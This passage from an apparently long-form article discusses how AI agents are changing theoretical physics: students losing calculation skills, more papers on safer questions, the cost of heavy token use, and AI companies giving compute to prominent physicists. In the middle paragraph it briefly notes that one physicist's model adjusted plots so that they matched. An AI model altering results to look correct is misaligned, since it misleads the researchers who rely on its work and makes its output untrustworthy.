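Long calculations used to help young theorists make a name for themselves and develop intuition. Karch says that someone who does enough mechanical problems eventually understands the concepts behind them, and he doesn't see how students could skip this stage. Raju has paused taking doctoral students until he has a clearer idea of what awaits them. Some students now earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems to train AI models. Karch calls this good pocket money but not a career, and it comes without health insurance.

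The remaining 60 weeks of the example also require judgement. If fewer people learn it, choosing questions and checking agents' work could become slower just as calculation starts to take almost no time. Nobody has measured this effect, and it will take years to appear, because the physicists who supervise agents today trained without them.

Tilloy takes the opposite view of the lost skills. He was proud of his skill with equations, but thinks that spending much time on such work will soon be unprofessional. Physicists no longer extract square roots by hand or write machine code, and he wants them to give up some understanding of the details again and think at a higher level. One weakness of this comparison is that a square-root routine gives the right answer every time, while Schwartz's model adjusted plots to make them match. As long as agents make such mistakes, someone has to understand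 the details well enough to notice them. But students might learn those details by checking agents' calculations instead of doing all their own.

Others also expect to gain from the change. Harlow isn't sad that the old way of doing physics is ending. Raju says that AI may free physicists from the "shut up and calculate" tradition and let them stop and think. Einstein, after all, was better known for thought experiments than for long calculations. Such a gain is plausible for Harlow's kind of work, since calculation was never the main part of it.

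So far there is little evidence that physicists are using the freed time this way. They are writing more papers, and the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a shift towards safer questions. Before agents became common, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had similarly found that AI helped individual scientists' careers but narrowed the range of topics that science as a whole studied. Universities reward papers, and faster calculation doesn't change that. A postdoc who needs a job next autumn probably can't spend a year thinking, as a professor with a permanent post can.

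### Who gets the computing

An agent that does an expert's day of calculation for under three dollars should help poorer institutions most. A physicist without students or a computing cluster can now do work that used to need both, and models have made unfamiliar subfields easier to enter.

Intensive use costs more. Schwartz advises students to buy a $20-a-month subscription, but *The Vibe Physics Human Moat* objects that nobody could repeat his project on one. He used about 27.5 million input tokens and 8.6 million output tokens, which would cost about $700 at Astra's release prices, or nearly three years of the subscription. The real gap is smaller because subscriptions usually provide more tokens per dollar than list prices do, but it grows quickly for someone who runs hundreds of agents.

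Some of the heaviest users don't pay the full price. OpenAI gives Karch his subscription. Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more tokens, and gave them to him when he said he would have to try it to find out. Chandrasekaran, who also works for OpenAI, used 400 million tokens, which would have cost about $1,200 at the average rate for Astra's runs in TheoPhysEval. That is a small sum next to a professor's salary, but a large one for a student in a country where it is several months' pay.

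The gifts let companies influence which physicists, and so which problems, get the most computing. They also give well-known scientists a reason to speak well of the models. A public fund that awarded computing time on the merits of a proposal, as many supercomputer centres do, would reduce both problems. But it wouldn't give outsiders access to the unreleased models behind the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs.
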